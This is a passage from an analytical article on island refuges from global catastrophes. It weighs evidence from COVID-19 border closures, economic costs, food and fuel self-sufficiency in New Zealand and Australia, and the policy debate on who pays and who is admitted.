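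In a regression on 36 islands, time at level 4 and GDP per person together explained 58% of the variation in excess mortality. The model uses the cube root of mortality to stop a few extreme values from dominating, and each extra day at level 4 lowers that cube root by 0.006. For an island with 125 excess deaths per 100,000, another 100 days at level 4 would lower the cube root from 5 to 4.4, which corresponds to 85 deaths per 100,000.

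Other results in the same study make it much less clear that longer closures saved lives. The next table gives excess deaths per 100,000 for islands grouped by income and by time at level 4. The median for each row separates shorter times from longer ones.

| Islands | Never at level 4 | Shorter closure | Longer closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 27.5 | 102.8 | 42.3 |
| Poorest third | – | 152.6 | 12.2 |
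| Middle third | 5.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Richest third | 45.4 | 29.3 | 28.9 |

The nine islands that never reached level 4 did at least as well as those that stayed at it longest. They include Iceland, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda, which all had negative excess mortality and quarantined arrivals. Singapore and China also never reached level 4, although both pursued elimination. Quarantining arrivals may therefore matter more than banning most of them.

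The benefit of a longer closure also appears only among the poorest islands. In the richest third, islands with long and short closures had almost identical mortality. Each of those groups has only five islands, so the comparison is rough, but the leading refuge candidates are rich, and the study provides the least evidence about them. Many of the longest closures were in the Pacific. The six countries of Oceania that stayed longest at level 4 are all recorded as having exactly zero excess deaths, which looks more like an assumption in the underlying estimates than a count.

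Long border closures may also have been partly a result of low infection. A government with no cases has a good reason to keep its border shut, while one with thousands of cases a day gains little from keeping travelers out. Governments chose their strategies, and they tended to choose elimination where it looked feasible, although *The great divide*, Boyd and colleagues' 2025 briefing on the study, calls the pandemic a "natural experiment". The study also didn't adjust for vaccination coverage or trust in government.

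The effect of speed is even harder to judge. The number of days before a country reached level 4 had no significant relationship with its mortality, but the authors counted from 1 January 2020 for every country, not from the arrival of the virus. New Zealand and Taiwan count as almost equally fast because they reached level 4 within a day of each other, although this was 20 days after the first case in New Zealand and 58 days after the first in Taiwan. The lack of a relationship is therefore little evidence on whether a refuge must close quickly.

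Other research on border closures has also had mixed results. Boyd and colleagues cite one study that found no evidence in favor of closing international borders and another, covering 166 countries, that found total closures slowed transmission for a time.

### Government as well as geography

The association with closed borders weakens further when the model includes corruption. Corruption data existed for only 19 of the islands. Among these, each day at level 4 was associated with a decrease of 0.004 in the cube root of excess mortality before adjusting for corruption. After the adjustment, the decrease was 0.002 and no longer statistically significant. Islands with less corruption had fewer deaths, though this result was significant in only one of the three models in the results table.

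One possible explanation is that well-run countries kept their borders closed for longer and also saved lives by other means, which would make the closures look more effective than they were. The other is that good government may make border closures work, because officials who take bribes let people through. Boyd and colleagues think both play a part. Nineteen islands are too few to separate the two effects, but a refuge would need competent government in either case.

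A 2026 preprint, *Democracy’s crisis advantage seems conditional*, found that more democratic islands had lower excess mortality, while elsewhere the link disappeared after adjustment for wealth, population and preparedness. Boyd thinks this is probably because closing borders and stamping out outbreaks depend on public consent. That would bear on how islanders would feel about living in a refuge, a question he and Wilson left open in 2020. However, the result comes from 29 islands, and the democracy and corruption scores are so closely related that the preprint leaves corruption out of this part of the analysis. The findings on democracy and corruption may well both reflect good government.

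### The economic cost

Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border restrictions and GDP growth across the 193 jurisdictions, and concluded that strict restrictions "may not significantly harm economies".

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. They measured growth as the change in a five-year geometric mean of GDP per person, which spreads one bad year over five. A 10% fall in GDP in 2020 lowers the measure by only about two percentage points, so a real loss is easy to miss. A loss still appears among the richest third of countries. From 2019 to 2020, those with long closures had growth of −0.9% on this measure, against 1.2% for those with short closures and 0.6% for those that never reached level 4. In Oceania, by contrast, countries with longer closures grew faster.

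The data suggest that closing its border does not ruin a country. But these countries could still trade goods, so the 2017 model's prediction of far larger costs for New Zealand without trade remains untested.

### Six rich islands to the end of 2023

Two years is too short to tell whether an island prevented deaths or postponed them. Summers, Kerr and colleagues (2025) followed the six island members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for four years in *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes*. The team's briefing for the Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand research group, lists each country's strategy and when it brought in intense border controls.

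| Country | Main strategy | Border controls from | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | exclusion/elimination | March 2020 | 20 |
| Australia | exclusion/elimination | March 2020 | 137 |
| Iceland | suppression/mitigation | March 2020 | 137 |
| Japan | suppression/mitigation | April 2020 | 226 |
| Ireland | suppression/mitigation | April 2020 | 229 |
| United Kingdom | suppression/mitigation | June 2020 | 390 |

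The countries that acted earliest did best, and the three leading refuge candidates again did better than the others. New Zealand's advantage lasted after the virus had spread through the country, which suggests that holding it off until people had vaccines prevented many deaths rather than just delaying them. New Zealand's restrictions also had the lowest median strictness score of the six countries. Once a country has eliminated a virus, people can live fairly normally behind its border, at least between outbreaks.

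Iceland complicates the case for elimination. It ended level with Australia without adopting that strategy or imposing a lockdown, although very extensive testing gave it a period of elimination in 2020. Ireland complicates the economic case, since it ranked with Australia and New Zealand on growth and unemployment despite its higher mortality. Summers and her co-authors attribute this partly to its technology and pharmaceutical companies, many of them based there for tax reasons. With only six countries, one or two exceptions can change the overall result.

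### Would a deadlier pathogen be easier to keep out?

COVID-19 was also a milder test than the pandemics for which people propose refuges would be. About 1.9% of people with known infections had died by the end of 2021. Baum and Adams give fatality rates of 11% for SARS in 2003, 15% for smallpox, and 19% to 65% for Ebola, depending on where the patients were. Global supply chains suffered relatively little, and an island that ran short of something could usually still import it.

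Baum and Adams think a deadlier disease could make isolation easier, because people would be more determined to avoid it. COVID-19 gives some support to this. People became less willing to stay isolated as vaccines made infection less dangerous, and Western Australia reopened once it judged that the benefits of isolation no longer outweighed the drawbacks. Its tourism industry had pushed hard for reopening, but few others would have backed it if the disease had been killing one patient in seven.

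However, a refuge depends on quarantine staff, nurses and power-plant engineers, and a deadly disease could leave too few of them able to work. Baum and Adams note that this applies only if the pathogen has already got in, but fear could keep people at home after only a handful of cases. A collapse abroad would also bring problems that COVID-19 did not. Western Australia would have no buyers for its iron ore, and far more people might try to reach a refuge by boat.

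Stronger motivation makes the pathogen less likely to get in, but the loss of staff makes it harder to recover if it does. A deadlier pathogen would therefore probably cause fewer outbreaks on the island, though each would be much more dangerous. New Zealand and Australia both survived repeated quarantine failures because they still had enough staff to test people, trace contacts and isolate cases, and large numbers of health workers were not dying at the time.

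How easily a pathogen spreads may matter more to a refuge than how lethal it is. In January 2022, Baum and Adams wrote that refuges might fail only against a pathogen significantly more infectious than the original virus, and within three months Omicron seemed to be one. A pathogen as infectious as Omicron and as lethal as smallpox might force a refuge to cut off all outside contact. China and Western Australia traded throughout, so their success doesn't show how long an advanced economy could last without trade.

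## What a refuge would need, and how the idea was taken up

Boyd and Wilson never claimed that the top-ranked islands were ready to serve as refuges. They meant the rankings to show where preparation would do the most good. The University of Otago announced the first three of the proposals below with the 2020 ranking, and Boyd and Wilson added the other two in 2021:

- Rehearse rapid border controls, so that the government can act before an infected traveler lands.
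- Invest in self-sufficiency and other resilience measures, so that the country can get through a long isolation.
- Plan jointly with other promising refuges, above all between Australia and New Zealand, so that they can support each other.
- Reword the Sendai framework, the United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, so that it calls for measures against global catastrophic and existential threats.
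- Discuss island refuges at international summits, so that governments have considered the idea before anyone needs it.

Rehearsal is probably the cheapest of these, and it addresses the speed of closure, which the rankings left out. New Zealand could also build on its border control system, which, according to an early briefing from the Public Health Communication Centre, is already very well developed, mainly to protect the country's farms from foreign organisms.

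International rules may allow a refuge to close its borders. Boyd said in 2019 that the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border outbreaks, do not generally support border closures. But Boyd and colleagues later pointed out that a country refusing entry for more than 24 hours must give the World Health Organization its public health reasons, and that the wording seems to permit a closure if those reasons are compelling.

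The two international proposals would probably achieve less. The Sendai framework is voluntary, so new wording could encourage governments to prepare but not force them to. Still, Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library and concluded, in a summary on the Adapt Research blog, that risks of human extinction had not received appropriate attention in international governance.

In reply to a reader of Boyd and Wilson's 2022 summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Boyd recommended preparing at least two islands, in different hemispheres, in case one fails. A joint plan between Australia and New Zealand would cover only the Southern Hemisphere. That matters more for a nuclear winter than for a pandemic, but an outbreak in one country can quickly reach the other if people keep flying between them, so the plan would have to settle when the two countries close their borders to each other.

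### Food without fuel

The third premise of the refuge argument is that an island's people can sustain technological society on their own. Boyd and Wilson tested it in their study of abrupt sunlight reduction, published online in 2022 and in print in 2023. In such an event, for example after a nuclear war or a very large eruption, less sunlight suddenly reaches the Earth's surface and harvests fall around the world.

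Boyd and Wilson first estimated how much food 38 island nations could produce after nuclear wars of different sizes. They took estimates of the food energy each country produces per person and reduced them by the losses that other researchers had modeled for each war. Even after the largest war, which puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, five countries (Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu) stayed above the study's minimum of 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight.

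New Zealand's crops would shrink by 61% in the worst case, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023). A 61% cut to the country's normal output would leave about 3,700 kilocalories per person per day, well above the minimum. According to a passage of the study quoted in the Taipei Times (2023), Australia could feed "many tens of millions of extra people". Boyd and Wilson regard the modeled losses as close to a worst case and mention another estimate of about 30 million tonnes of soot for a war between the United States and Russia.

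A pandemic would not dim the sun, so islands that pass this test should be able to grow enough food during one if farming can continue. However, New Zealand's food surplus is less flexible than its size suggests. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that the country's current production of frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone there after a nuclear war. Most of the calories New Zealand exports are in dairy products, which need machinery, trucks and refrigeration to reach people.

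A refuge needs more than food, as the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu show. They came 17th and 20th in the 2020 pandemic ranking, but they pass the food test, which Japan fails. Jehn and colleagues note that both produce a large food surplus but lack the infrastructure and manufacturing to sustain an industrial society without trade. Their people might well survive by keeping to traditional ways of life, but this would not preserve the technology that Boyd and Wilson want a refuge to protect.

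Boyd and Wilson used New Zealand as a case study for the harder question of technology. They revisited a concern from a 1987 study, which had found the country severely at risk in a nuclear war because it depended on trade and imported energy. They found that New Zealand had precarious energy supplies and too little capacity to manufacture essential components, and warned that failures in these systems could cause rapid social breakdown. The table lists the main weak points from their forum summary and shows whether each would also matter in a pandemic.

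| Weak point | Situation in New Zealand | Also a problem in a pandemic? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | The country imports all its refined fuel and has closed its only refinery | Yes, if suppliers stop shipping |
| Parts and materials | Imports include valves, lubricants, tire rubber, chemicals and electronics | Yes, if suppliers stop shipping |
| Expertise | Foreign specialists often fly in to repair essential machinery | Yes, even if cargo keeps moving |
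| Distribution | Food travels almost entirely by road | Yes, through the lack of fuel |
| Data | Some major banks keep operational data overseas | Yes, if foreign data centers fail |
| Staff | Fear could drive people out of the cities and away from work | Yes, perhaps more than after a distant war |
| Harvests | Colder, darker weather cuts yields | No |

Almost every weak point also applies in a pandemic, and the need for foreign specialists becomes a bigger problem because closing the border to people keeps them out. The main difference is that a pandemic leaves refineries, factories and ships intact, so trade could resume sooner than after a nuclear war if enough skilled people survive abroad to run them. But in the collapse that a refuge is meant to outlast, there may be no such people left.

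These findings led Boyd and Wilson to disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written in *The Precipice* (2020) that New Zealand would probably come through such a catastrophe with most of its technology and institutions. They think it could instead fall back to something like 18th-century farming as fuel ran down and irreplaceable parts failed. Turchin and Green's guess of a mid-20th-century level lies between the two. The case study makes the worst outcome plausible but gives no probability for it. Much would depend on how well the government rationed fuel in the first months.

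So the third premise doesn't reliably hold for New Zealand as it is now. Australia looks stronger, with a large energy surplus and more industry. In a 2026 blog post, *Resiliency Examples to Global Catastrophic Risk among Island Jurisdictions*, Wilson and Ragnarsson add that Australia makes some vaccines and generic medicines and grows the poppies for 37% of the world's legal morphine. It also produces chemicals that New Zealand could use to make medicines after trade ended. But they warn that strengths like these may be "somewhat superficial" until someone traces the imports they depend on. Boyd and Wilson's detailed case study covers only New Zealand.

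### Australia against every catastrophe

Jehn and colleagues published a review in August 2026 that is the broadest attempt so far to place island refuges within research on global catastrophes. They searched an open catalog of academic work, found 3,200 matching documents and narrowed them to 75. Specialists on subjects such as volcanoes, cyberattacks and nuclear winter then added 77 that the search had missed, so just over half of the final 152 came from experts' own knowledge, with no shared search method.

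They recorded any factor that a document linked to resilience, even if only one document mentioned it, and then noted which countries the documents named and which others seemed to fit. Australia was the only country the documents directly named as resilient to all three groups of catastrophe: loss of sunlight, collapse of infrastructure, and pandemics. No country was resilient to every hazard. An island can shut out a disease more easily than a mainland country, but is further from help when its electricity grid fails.

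The results for pandemics differ from Boyd and Wilson's rankings. Jehn and colleagues found that Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries have nearly all the helpful characteristics except remoteness, and they thought Norway might do especially well because of its oil and hydropower. They considered Iceland promising but very small and very dependent on trade. These judgments give more weight to hospitals and institutions than to keeping the pathogen out altogether, which makes sense for a pandemic like COVID-19 but less so for one that kills a large share of those infected.

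They warn that the list of countries is illustrative, not a definitive ranking, and that other countries may be just as resilient but not have been studied. Boyd was also one of the three authors who selected documents from the search, which is another reason not to treat the review as outside confirmation of his rankings.

Jehn and colleagues also give Australia and New Zealand a more modest role than restarting civilization on their own. They write that even Australia needs continued trade and cooperation, and they suggest that the two countries could become "anchor points" that hold stocks of food and seed, keep essential industries going and coordinate the international response. This role is more believable, given the case study's findings about diesel and spare parts.

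### What New Zealand's government did with it

The case study grew into the Aotearoa NZ Catastrophe Resilience Project (NZCat), which philanthropic donors fund. Boyd, Wilson and several colleagues used a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere as their test case. They profiled the hazard using a method from Switzerland's national risk assessment and discussed the profile with experts at a workshop in February 2023. Staff from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had agreed to attend but became too busy. The team then surveyed and interviewed people in the sectors most important to survival.

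Later in 2023 the department consulted the public on critical infrastructure. In *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues urged it to distinguish "survival infrastructure", which provides water, food, heating, sewerage, energy and communications, from other critical infrastructure. They wanted providers to be able to deliver a minimum service without imported fuel, parts or expertise. They also wanted the government to build things the country lacks, such as a biodiesel refinery, domestic data storage and more coastal ships. In a later post on the Adapt Research blog, Boyd and others judged that the country's coastal shipping was far from ready for a global catastrophe, including an extreme pandemic.

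Their most encouraging calculation was that canola grown on about 1% of New Zealand's grain land could supply enough biodiesel for the minimum farming needed to feed the population. If that is roughly right, the country could fix one of its most dangerous weaknesses with that land and a refinery. They doubted that the crop or the refinery would be commercially viable in normal times, so the government would have to pay.

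They also criticized the scale the department had used to rate disasters, which treated ten deaths as "extreme". A bad bus crash could score as high on that scale as the 1918 influenza, which killed about 9,000 New Zealanders, so the ratings gave the government no reason to spend more on the largest risks.

The Royal Commission on COVID-19 was a more obvious opportunity for the refuge idea. Its second report, published in March 2026, covered February 2021 to October 2022 and described how hard it became to keep the virus out as more infectious variants arrived and people grew tired of restrictions (New Zealand Royal Commission of Inquiry, 2026). The report's 24 recommendations included presenting elimination as a temporary strategy and improving public health and economic modeling, according to the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*. Calling elimination temporary is sensible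 when a vaccine is coming, but a refuge whose trading partners had collapsed could not tell its people when elimination would end.

On the day the report came out, Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2026) published *Covid-19 Inquiry*, a briefing for the Public Health Communication Centre that Wilson co-wrote. They called for the capacity to close the border rapidly in the most severe pandemics and for a pandemic agreement with Australia, measures very close to those of the 2020 paper.

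In July, the New Zealand Government accepted all 63 recommendations from the inquiry's two phases in some form, 21 of them in full (*Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry*, 2026). The main measures it highlighted were better-targeted financial support, faster publication of official advice, and a review of the Health Act in place of a separate pandemic law. Health Minister Simeon Brown emphasized that restrictions had lasted too long and cost too much. The review could still lead to the rapid closure power that Boyd and Wilson have wanted since 2018, but shorter and cheaper restrictions now have more political support.

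Neither the Commission nor any government, including New Zealand's, is known to have adopted an island refuge as policy. New Zealand closed its border in 2020, but it did so to protect its own people from COVID-19, and it has not since announced any preparations for the long isolation a refuge would face.

The press took more interest, and in February 2023 newspapers in countries as far apart as Ireland and Taiwan reported on the best islands for surviving a nuclear war. Wilson warned in The Irish Times of "a false security for New Zealand".

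### Who pays, who gets in and who decides

The fourth premise is that preparing in advance is worth the cost. The 2017 model estimated the cost of closing the border, but a refuge would also have to pay for refineries, ships and stockpiles every year, whether or not a catastrophe comes. In the forum summary, Boyd and Wilson called their list of measures "not yet recommendations" and left the cost-effectiveness analysis for later. They argued that many of the measures would also be useful in ordinary times, for example by cutting emissions or preventing routine breakdowns. This is a good reason to start with those measures, but it does not show that the whole list is worth the cost.

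In their submission, Boyd and colleagues proposed that the government borrow to build survival infrastructure immediately and repay the debt over the infrastructure's lifetime, so that everyone who benefits contributes. They also suggested higher taxes on people able to pay. The proposal shares the cost fairly among present and future New Zealanders. But they based their case on New Zealand's own survival and left open whether other countries should contribute, even though a refuge that helped to rebuild the world would benefit everyone.

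Boyd and Wilson have written much less about who should be let in. Boyd told North & South that before COVID-19 they had considered only how to send stranded travelers home. In the forum summary they treat outsiders mainly as a security problem. They write that Australia might attract refugees or invaders and would need to plan for them, and that New Zealand might need drones, fighter jets or alliances. Yet in the same study they estimate that Australia would have enough spare food for tens of millions of people, so a food shortage would be a poor reason to turn refugees away.

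In a pandemic, the better reason for excluding people is the risk of infection, and quarantine can reduce that risk without excluding everyone. Wilson and Ragnarsson report that Howard Springs, a quarantine facility in northern Australia, had no failures during COVID-19, but this doesn't establish how many people such a facility could process in a crisis. Boyd and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that experts in ethics and law needed to work on their closure scenario.

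The 2020 paper also left the question of what islanders think of the plan to further research. Jehn and colleagues suggest using citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public deliberate and make recommendations, to decide between competing kinds of resilience. Ireland has held several, and some led to successful referendums. The public also needs information to give informed consent, but in 2022 New Zealand's National Risk Register was classified. In the submission, Boyd and colleagues argued that the public cannot properly authorize large spending on resilience without knowing the risks, which is hard to dispute.

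Another objection is that refuges could draw money and attention away from preventing catastrophes. Jehn and colleagues say that prevention is always preferable, and they cite the United Kingdom, which deliberately put prevention ahead of resilience to the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. They answer the objection by saying that some catastrophes, such as volcanic eruptions, can't be prevented at present. This answer is weaker for engineered pandemics, which people cause and might therefore prevent.

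Wilson replied in 2019 that a refuge is like an insurance policy, which has to be in place before the disaster. The comparison works as long as the refuge is cheap to prepare. Rehearsing a border closure or growing some canola would hardly compete with laboratory safety or disease surveillance for money, but building all the survival infrastructure on the list might.
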